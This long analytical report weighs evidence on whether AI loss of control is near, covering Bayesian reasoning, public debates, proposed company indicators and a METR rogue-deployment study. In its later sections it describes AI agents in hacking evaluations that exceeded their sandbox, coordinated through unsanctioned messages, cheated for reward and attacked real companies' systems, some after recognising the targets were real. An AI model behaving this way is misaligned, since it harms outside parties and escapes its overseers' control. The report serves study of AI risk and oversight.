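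**Current models may lack something essential.** Wiblin's candidates are learning from few examples, coping with situations far from the training data, and original insight. This worry has a poor recent record. In October 2025 insiders were naming continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) and other missing pieces as obstacles to useful agents. Two months later the agents were useful, though Wiblin could see no progress on those obstacles. In July he regarded a single original result in mathematics as ambiguous evidence and said that the renaissance he once expected had not arrived. But by October Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, could point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Wiblin had asked for flashes of insight rather than methodical searching, so he might still be unconvinced, but methodical searching has achieved a lot.

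**Skill at checkable tasks may not carry over to other work.** Companies train models by having them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever works. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with code and mathematics, but much harder for running a business, where the results of a decision may take months to appear. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a seating application and ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a separate test of month-long office projects, the best model fully completed a task about 3% of the time.

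The gap is real, but nobody has measured whether it is widening or shrinking. Wiblin describes progress on messy work as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". The freelance-job results that Christiano cited suggest faster progress than the café does. Breaking into a computer is one of the checkable tasks, since the attacker finds out at once whether it worked. A model that can't run a café may therefore still be dangerous on a network, so weak carry-over to messy work protects jobs better than it protects against attacks like the one in July.

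**Computing power may limit the speed-up.** If Anthropic replaced its whole staff with AI, it would still need chips to run experiments and train models. Wiblin says the pace of research might then only double, or might increase ten- or twentyfold. One researcher told him that some tasks that took a year during a PhD a decade ago now take an afternoon, a gain of about 365-fold. Yet progress in the field has stayed roughly constant, because the remaining problems got harder. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding more agents and chips also adds waste and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. It still expects momentous and socially destabilising changes within a few years.

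This is probably the best of the four reasons, because it would hold even if AI acquired every missing skill. But even doubling the pace would matter a great deal to Russell's comparison. If loss of control is ten years away at the present pace, doubling the pace brings it to five, while the time needed to solve control stays the same unless AI speeds up that work too. Wiblin adds that by around 2030 the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer expand by taking chips from phones and games. Progress would then slow, which makes a long wait more likely if the breakthrough hasn't come by then but doesn't reduce the danger in the next three years.

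Together, the four reasons support spreading the forecast over more years, but they don't rule out the early ones. They greatly weaken the case for being sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2028, but barely weaken Hubinger's estimate, which left nearly a 90% chance that extinction would not happen within ten years.

### The precursors that had not appeared

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis disputes *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He says both rely on an argument that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and turns out to be lethally misaligned. El Louadi looked for three precursors in the record up to November 2025: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment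 that resists correction. He found none, and concludes that their absence after sixty years "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

Bayes' rule shows how large that update should be:

*odds after = odds before × P(no precursors | danger is near) ÷ P(no precursors | danger is not near)*

Suppose someone gave a 10% chance that the danger was near, and thought there was an even chance of seeing precursors by late 2025 if it was near and no chance if it was not. Seeing none would then be half as likely if the danger was near, so the 10% would fall to about 5%. But under the theory, self-improvement takes off once machines are good enough at AI research, which those of 1975 or 2005 plainly were not. Their failure to improve themselves is almost equally likely whether the theory is true or false, so only the last few of the sixty years change the odds much.

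El Louadi's evidence about those years is weaker than it looks. One of his graphs shows AI improving smoothly, with no sudden acceleration, but he explains that it plots predicted performance rather than benchmark results. He calculated the predictions from the growth in computing power using a scaling law, a formula that assumes smooth improvement. The graph therefore could not have shown AI speeding up by improving itself, even if that had happened. A second graph shows annual gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores cannot go above 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

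El Louadi makes a better case when he claims that humans designed every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025. But later evidence has affected this precursor, recursive self-improvement, more than the others. In 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a shift from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. According to Wiblin's summary, Anthropic says its model Claude now writes 80% of the code the company merges. El Louadi's picture of models as passive objects of human research is therefore out of date. Anthropic still discusses full recursive self-improvement as something that would happen in the future, so his strict version, which is sustained and fully autonomous, has not been observed.

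The July incident is relevant to the second precursor because it looks like a limited form of strategic behaviour. The agents found ways to communicate and coordinate that OpenAI had not anticipated, and used them to get around the limits on their test. Nothing since has confirmed the third precursor, lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. Waiting for it would make little sense, because a warning would be useless by then.

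Anyone who lowered their estimate in 2025 because the precursors were missing should raise it now that two of them have partly appeared. The size of the increase depends on how strongly these partial signs point to the full versions. El Louadi's own table lists superintelligent misalignment as speculative but dates it at "5-10+ years", which is not very far off for a speculative risk.

### Pinker and Alexander

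The best-known exchange of the autumn began on 20 September, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a spectator sport. He set out his objections in the letter instead, calling most doom scenarios "preposterous".

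Pinker first objects that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it cannot know more about the world than observation and experiment have shown.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the process that produced GPT-6 will produce GPT-7, 8 and 9. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also cites a 2017 joke paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions. Size does have several dimensions, since a snake is long but not tall, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He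 grants that AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects further improvement to close the gaps. He also notes that Pinker expressed doubts about further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, each time just before AI improved again.

Alexander has the stronger case, at least about abilities. The single factor is less decisive than he suggests, because newer models have usually had more of every kind of training, which would make their scores rise together even without one underlying ability. The café shows how uneven the resulting abilities can be, but they could still be enough for a takeover if the strong ones included hacking and persuasion. Pinker is more convincing about experiments. However clever an AI is, it cannot deduce the outcome of a drug trial or a training run, so it has to wait for the results. This argument is close to Wiblin's fourth reason, and it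 concerns speed more than what AI can ultimately do.

The second objection is that doom scenarios, such as the classic one in which an AI sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, rest on a confusion between intelligence and a desire to dominate. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news summary of the letter, reports that Pinker objects both to this confusion and to the assumption that an AI would pursue one goal so madly. In an earlier debate he said the mistake was to imagine that a clever tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied by citing instrumental convergence, the idea that a system might seek power merely as a means, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. The July agents partly fit this reply, since they took over computers to score well, but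 they never treated people as obstacles.

Pinker (2026) continued in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which quotes the ending of *AI 2027*, where a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He remarks that 2027, the year its forecasters considered most likely, was about six weeks away. But the killing in the passage he quotes takes place in mid-2030, so his joke works only by conflating the threshold that the title dates to 2027 with extinction.

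Pinker's objection to the probabilities is stronger. Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and no calculation yields such a figure. Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that scores the exchange like a boxing match, that Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". That is a fair criticism of their precision, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because someone who can't justify 25% can't justify 0.1% either. Robbins also mentions Pinker's view that AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity is a kind of insurance, and Alexander's answer that people will hand over the power themselves. This dependence does offer protection today, but the protection would gradually disappear if companies automated the factories and power plants.

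The two men's practical positions are closer than their tone suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, liability and human control. Alexander also wants more safety research, and an international agreement to slow AI down. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he didn't feel they had made progress, though he said this might be his own bias.

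### Suspicion and distraction

Other critics object to the people who give the warnings. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes how, after Coxon's resignation, social media accounts accused those who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, either to promote left-wing politics or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston, who sides with the accused, says that industry insiders amplified the accusation and that it gained sway in the White House. The alleged funding of the warnings and the motives of the insiders are good reasons to check each side's claims carefully, but neither is evidence of whether AI agents can escape control. President Trump's administration has not taken a single position on AI. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* covers a White House summit at which AI companies promised to police themselves, and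 a leaked split among Trump's aides over AI policy.

Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes the more reasonable objection that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they build the technology. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the news is credulous about industry voices and labels critics "sceptics". Talking Points Memo cites a related point from Marcus, that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields it would supposedly come from. That seems right for biological weapons or military strategy, but it is much less persuasive against the claim that AI is taking over AI research, because insiders are the main witnesses to that.

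The most common criticism is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Researchers made it against an earlier open letter about AI, well before 2026. El Louadi takes his version from Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, and Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term surveillance capitalism for business models that profit from personal data. He lists three effects: money and political attention go to hypothetical problems, the biggest companies get to present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public comes to accept job losses, bias and concentrated power as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. Marcus says that the constant focus on the end of the world has made the present situation worse. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns that this focus could drown out more sober discussion, and adds that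 AI might help prevent other disasters, for instance by speeding up vaccine design.

If warnings of imminent danger distract from other problems, that is a reason to discuss those problems more, but the warnings could still be true. The criticism also assumes that attention to one problem reduces attention to the other, which El Louadi does not measure. Independent oversight and liability, which Pinker recommends for today's risks, would also constrain a company that was about to lose control of its systems. Other remedies create a sharper conflict. If a government let a few trusted companies keep the most capable models, for example, that might reduce the danger of misuse but increase the concentration of power that Whittaker and Zuboff warn about.

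### Facts, speed and control

Some of these disagreements are about facts. El Louadi and Anthropic give different accounts of the share of AI research that AI already does, partly because they wrote at different times. Wiblin is unsure whether training on checkable tasks improves messy work, which is also a factual question, and he suspects that the companies know more about it than they publish. Another factual question is whether agents that cheat on tests will come to treat people as obstacles.

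Other disagreements are about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI will one day outperform people at nearly everything and still deny that this would change the world quickly. Wiblin's fourth reason and Pinker's point about experiments are also about speed. People who agree on the current facts can still disagree about whether automated research would go twice as fast or twenty times as fast, and the answer greatly changes *L*, in Russell's terms.

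The remaining disagreements are about what counts as control. Narayanan and Kapoor place it in the institutions that decide where to use AI, and those were still working after July. Christiano asks whether anyone could stop a system that resisted. Those institutions have never had to try this with a system more capable than themselves. Whittaker asks who has control in the first place. Under the definition that Chin and colleagues use, most people could lose control of their future to three or four companies even if the companies' AI followed its instructions exactly.

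## What would count as evidence of an imminent danger?

An event is evidence that a danger is near only if it is more likely to happen when the danger is near than when it is not. How frightening the event is does not matter in itself. Statisticians call the ratio of the two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, used earlier for El Louadi's missing precursors, multiplies the starting odds that the danger is near by this ratio.

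Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that loss of control is near, and then looks for either a frightening incident or a rarer sign. The 5% is invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Chance if danger is near | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes, if it happens | 5% becomes, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening incident | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | About 9% | About 1% |
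| Rarer sign | 60% | 4% | 15 | About 44% | About 2% |

The 9% can be worked out by imagining 1,000 possible worlds, with danger near in 50 of them. The incident happens in 45 of those 50 and in 475 of the other 950, so danger is near in 45 of the 520 worlds where it happens. The rarer sign appears in 30 of the 50 dangerous worlds but only 38 of the others, so danger is near in 30 of the 68 worlds where it appears, or about 44%. The incident is more likely than the rarer sign when danger is near, but it is weaker evidence because it also happens in half the worlds where danger is not near.

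The absence of an incident would be more informative than an incident. If the danger were real, an incident would almost certainly occur, so a long period without one would lower the probability of danger from 5% to about 1%, provided that people would hear about any incident that occurred.

Two such incidents would raise the 5% to about 15%, but only if they were independent. Two people who warn about the same incident provide little more evidence than one. The September warnings relied on much of the same evidence, so counting the speakers overstates its strength.

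The test also distinguishes evidence that a danger is real from evidence that it is close. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026), the reasons for alarm are clear without inside knowledge: AI already surpasses people in important domains, companies keep improving it rapidly, and no one knows how to keep its behavior reliably in line with human goals. These are good reasons to expect trouble at some point. But all three could be true for ten years before anyone lost control, so they do little to show how close the danger is.

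### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that anyone who waits for an unmistakable sign will wait too long. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students answer a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and is reassured by how calm the others look.

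He thinks a fire alarm ends this standoff because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. An alarm can empty a building this way even when it is weak evidence of a fire. It is weaker evidence than smoke coming from under a door, and he could not recall an alarm in his own life that had signaled a real fire.

Yudkowsky expects no such moment for AI, because people will always be able to argue about what a sign means. The computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov showed some progress in AI, but mostly it showed that chess was easier for machines than people had assumed. He took it more seriously when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo won at the board game Go, because its methods were more general. But he could not say that it put human-level AI ten years away, and he thought nobody else could either.

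Yudkowsky also argues that major inventions tend to look distant until just before they arrive, even to the inventors, and that people outside the leading project know even less. In 1901, two years before their first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that it was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky once heard a panel of famous AI researchers agree that human-level AI was very far off, and asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions.

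He advises starting work now, however far off human-level AI may be. He borrows Russell's comparison to an alien landing. If we knew that aliens would arrive in thirty years, we would begin preparing today. The advice is sound, but it doesn't support the claim that the danger is close. If the world looks much the same whether human-level AI is two years away or fifty, then how it looks now has a likelihood ratio near one and barely favors either date. Someone who accepts the whole argument should distrust confident claims of imminence as much as confident denials.

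### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts accepts that people act less on a risk when others are watching, but she denies that fire alarms solve the problem, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks that when people do leave, as in schools and dormitories, it is often because an authority has told them to or the noise is unbearable. Many alarms are useful simply because they wake people who are asleep.

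If she is right, people rarely wait for one decisive signal, so its absence is less of a disaster. Concern builds as one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another agrees, and a third goes to look. She thinks this is how societies came to act on the ozone hole. Small groups were already worried and investigating before the US National Academy of Sciences issued an influential report in 1976. Concern about genetic engineering similarly spread from a few scientists to the Asilomar conference, though other scientists were opposed until the end. On this view, someone who doubts that AI is dangerous should weigh the evidence as it comes and correct for the pressure to look relaxed, rather than act merely because no decisive signal will ever arrive.

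Grace's most useful point is that people have to build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance, when doing so isn't embarrassing, how much smoke should trigger the siren and what everyone should do when it sounds. No development in AI will serve as an alarm by itself, but a company or government could create one by agreeing now on which results would make it stop. Her examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they will act in time when a danger develops much faster than the hole in the ozone layer did.

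### Did 2026 set off an alarm?

The July attack on Hugging Face was a sign of danger. By 27 July, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute, had published an essay, listed in Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, calling the attack a warning shot. The wider public reacted six weeks later, when Coxon resigned. His post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), and it reached legislators who had largely avoided the issue.

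Coxon's post contained little new evidence about AI. Its effect was mainly social, much as Yudkowsky would expect of an alarm. Yudkowsky wished a "Happy Coxon Day to all who will one day celebrate it". Tang (2026), a friend of Coxon and Hubinger, says in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that such claims are not new in AI circles, and that this one gained traction because safety researchers still inside the companies backed it. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* described a continuing "preference cascade", in which people voice a view they already held once they see others doing so. One example was David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI.

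But the year's events fit Grace's account better, because concern had been building before Coxon spoke. Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل يكون «الرجل الذي بقي» مفتاح إنقاذ العالم؟*, an Arabic newspaper article about the affair, describes two earlier American bills. In July a Democrat and a Republican introduced one that would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. On 3 September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced another that would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to twenty years.

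Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would come from terrible reasoning, follow a Hollywood movie and concern fairly trivial dangers, but the panic of 2026 was about extinction and followed a researcher's resignation. He had also expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on mocking talk of extinction until the end, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for pacing. Both predictions look wrong so far. His central claim has held up better, since no event that year produced agreement that the danger was near, let alone on what to do about it.

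### What companies could report

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has proposed building a kind of alarm. She wants AI companies to regularly publish figures about what happens inside them, because she thinks a runaway in AI research would first appear there. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in October 2025, lists the figures she wants.

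| What companies would report | What it would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best internal benchmark scores, every three months | Whether a company has models far ahead of its public ones | Models max out each benchmark, and a harder one replaces it |
| Share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed | How capable AI is, and how far staff rely on its judgement | Covers only code |
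| How much higher-level decision-making AI does | Whether humans still limit the pace of research | Hard to express as a number |
| Controlled trials of AI's effect on staff | Whether a speed-up is real or only felt | Results so far conflict |
| The most worrying cases of misalignment, such as a model lying and covering up logs | Whether models act against their developers | The company has to notice them first |
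| Whether researchers are making discoveries faster | Whether AI research has begun to accelerate | Arrives late |

Companies already publish benchmark scores, but usually when they release a model. A company could therefore keep a much stronger model for its own research while the public saw only modest improvements, as the leading company does in *AI 2027*. Publishing scores on fixed dates would reveal such a gap. Cotra still doubts that benchmarks alone would make anyone sound the alarm, since a perfect score on every current benchmark would not convince her that an AI could take over the world.

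She prefers the share of code changes in which AI did most of both the writing and the reviewing. This differs from the share of code that AI writes, which Anthropic put at 80%, because people may still check all of that code. Research cannot become extremely fast while people have to approve every step, so a low share on her measure would be good evidence that no runaway was under way. A high share would be weaker evidence of a runaway, since a company might just have become careless about checking code.

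Staff can also misjudge how much AI helps them, so Cotra wants companies to run randomised trials, in which some people work with AI and others without it. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report that a 2025 METR trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers. A later METR trial suggested that AI sped developers up, but it had methodological problems.

The clearest evidence would be a company making discoveries faster than before. Cotra calls this "a very late but also very clear signal" and thinks companies should certainly sound the alarm when they see it. But it might come too late. She thinks there may be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that nobody can control. Quarterly reports would provide about four readings in that time, and people might dismiss the first as a fluke.

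### The problem of confidentiality

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures secret, and some would embarrass them. Cotra considered two ways around this. Companies could send their data to an independent body that published only an industry average, but there are so few leading companies that people could probably guess whose figures were whose. Or a government agency could collect the data in confidence, as a central bank collects information from commercial banks to judge the risk to the financial system.

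She sees the appeal of an agency but doubts that it would work. Nobody yet knows exactly which indicators matter, so interpreting them takes open scientific discussion, and a small agency short of technical staff would probably do it too slowly. The agency would also struggle to convince everyone else, just as governments would have found it very hard to contain Covid-19 if they alone had seen the figures on its spread. Yudkowsky's account of alarms supports her, since an alarm lets people leave a building without embarrassment only if they know that others have heard it too.

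Evidence could also come from outside evaluators. According to Tang, Amodei and Altman committed in September to keeping such evaluators permanently on site. Evaluators could check figures that a company would never publish, but the public would depend on what the company allowed the evaluators to report.

### The AI Safety Clock

Symbolic clocks are simpler and get more attention. They are modelled on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept since 1947 and set in January 2026 at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. *Doomsday Clock 2026* (Rogers, 2026) explains that the *Bulletin* intends the clock to start conversations rather than to measure threats definitively. Critics call it a stunt built on subjective judgements, and The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports a worry that its repeated warnings could amount to crying wolf.

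IMD, a business school in Lausanne, runs a similar clock for AI. Midnight is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that acts without human oversight, could become dangerous to humanity. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD moved it to 20 minutes a year later (IMD, 2025) and to 18 minutes in March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page, staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds through a proprietary dashboard, then add their own research and expert opinion. They look at how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts and how far it can affect the physical world. They also consider regulation, which can move the clock back. But IMD gives no formula for converting these inputs into minutes, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

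A minute on the AI Safety Clock does not stand for a number of months or a probability. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, its founder, Wade, described the original 29 minutes to midnight as "about halfway there". If he meant half of an hour, then 18 minutes to midnight is 70% of the way, but it is unclear what the starting point is. The hand moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, a pace that would bring it to midnight around August 2028. IMD makes no such forecast and says it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI at all. The clock's setting does not rule out any outcome, so it would not be proved wrong if 2028 passed without uncontrolled AI.

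Many of IMD's reasons for the March move also do badly on the likelihood test. They include a rush of new models, tools for office work, humanoid robots, and the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove its safety guardrails for military use. We would expect nearly all of these from a booming industry whether or not loss of control was near. IMD also listed some signals to watch next, and that list is more informative than the number of minutes. One signal was AI systems coordinating with each other, which OpenAI's agents did four months later.

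### Who is speaking, and what do they stand to gain?

Until companies publish figures like Cotra's, much of the evidence will come from their employees. The more likely employees would be to give the same warnings if the danger were not near, the less weight those warnings deserve.

Ghaffary (2026) writes in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed predictions of imminent danger as attempts by technology leaders to advertise their products, present themselves as the best stewards or encourage regulation that suits them. This suspicion is most plausible when the predictions come from chief executives. Saying that their technology may soon be able to take over the internet is partly a boast, and a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one.

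Marketing explains the September warnings less well. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses while both companies were preparing to go public. It concludes that as marketing they would be "a massive failure". That may overstate the damage, since Anthropic still went public in November. But a company that wanted publicity would be unlikely to seek it through a researcher who accused it of gambling with people's lives.

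Those who resign have motives too. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI. But they also give up a well-paid job, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged to donate his equity. That makes money an unlikely motive, though it does not rule out a wish for attention. Christiano also spoke against the apparent interest of his own organisation. Ghaffary reports that in the week Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he said the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

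Reassuring claims deserve the same scrutiny, because a company about to sell shares also benefits when investors are calm. According to Al Bayan, Anthropic said after the July incident that it had examined hundreds of millions of conversations and found nothing as serious. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take it on trust, as they do Coxon's account of what executives say in private.

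A sincere warning can still be mistaken, so it is stronger evidence when it comes with a result that outsiders can examine. Al Bayan quotes Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, as writing that the more senior people at AI companies are, the more afraid they are. If so, the reason may be that they know more. But Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, and the most worried may have joined early and risen furthest. Big Technology accepts that many insiders earnestly believe in the danger, but calls the percentages they give for it guesswork.

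Such results are scarce because companies decide what to release, and they may redact the details that matter most. Tang reports that OpenAI admitted in its account of the July incident that its models had cheated before, which came to light only because they had now harmed another company. So a lack of public incidents may mean that none happened or that nobody disclosed them. The quiet period in the invented example would then be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

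### Five questions for any claim of imminence

Christiano's November warning shows how to use these questions.

1. **Which threshold?** Christiano means a takeover that nobody could reverse, so thresholds 4 and 5.
2. **By when?** "Soon" is not a date. He says within three years, so by November 2029.
3. **On what condition?** His "coin flip" applies only if developers take the fastest and easiest path.
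4. **On what evidence, and how likely would that evidence be if the danger was not near?** He relies on AI's progress in mathematics, the reported speed-up at Anthropic and the July incident. The speed-up has the most direct bearing on the date.
5. **What would prove it wrong?** Three years without a takeover would not refute someone who had put the risk at 15%. A good forecaster therefore also makes predictions that can fail sooner. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in AI's capabilities within a year or two. If progress has not sped up by November 2028, his argument will have lost its second step.

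## Can today's AI systems escape control or cause a catastrophe?

An AI system can cause a catastrophe by itself only if it has the ability, the opportunity and a tendency to act in harmful ways. A system that is very good at hacking but stops when it finds that a target is real lacks the tendency, while a reckless system has no opportunity if it runs on an isolated computer. When people use AI as a weapon, they are the ones who decide to cause harm, so they need only a capable system and access to it.

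At the start of 2026, the main argument for calm was that AI systems were not capable enough to escape control. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February's *International AI Safety Report* that these systems could not yet cause a loss of control in the report's strict sense, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was in the future. The closest thing to an update is Bengio's September essay, in which he described the summer's incidents as a preview of losing control. That description is compatible with the February judgement.

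At about the same time, METR studied a more modest kind of escape, a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents keep running without the company's permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess whether the agents they use internally could start one. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the findings, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it hard to shut down. In artificial scenarios, monitoring caught more than 80% of attempts. METR did not assess whether AI could weaken human control in more indirect ways.

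Even before the summer, METR thought a small escape was feasible. The incidents that became public in July showed how agents behave when they reach real systems.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software to break into and a hidden answer to retrieve. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public models have because it wanted to measure their full ability.

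The agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Over the following week, they also moved through OpenAI's own networks until they gained administrator access to a research cluster.

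PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. The team disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day and told Hugging Face. In Singal's account, Hugging Face told OpenAI, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first.

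OpenAI had a chance to act earlier, in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant, so they repaired the affected system and let the tests resume.

The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data, and some of Hugging Face's private test material ended up in a public dataset, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. OpenAI quarantined the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model never meant for release, and delayed its largest training runs.

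OpenAI attributed the incident to four behaviours: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that run had rewarded the cheating.

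Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were probably outside the scope of the task, but carried on. One held back, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, without improving their scores, because they wrongly believed that the grading software would check how they had found the answer.

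### Anthropic's models and four outside intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

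All four incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had meant each model to attack a fictional organisation on a simulated network, and told it that it had no internet access. That was false, because someone had configured the test environment wrongly. The models then did the following:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for a fictional target with the same name. In four runs it broke into the company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised each time that the company was real, and did not stop.
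- Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software to the public. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and viewed an individual's personal information, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

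In most cases, nobody stopped the models. An automatic security check removed Mythos 5's malicious software, and the research model stopped on its own, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July and, four days later, notified or tried to notify the first three organisations.

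Anthropic at first blamed the set-up more than the models, because the models had been instructed to attack and given a false statement about where they were. It made the same argument in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi. By September it had changed its mind and found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

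An experiment with Mythos 5 helped change its view. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge more possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. If Mythos 5 had simply been bad at telling a simulation from the internet, the copies should have made the same mistake.

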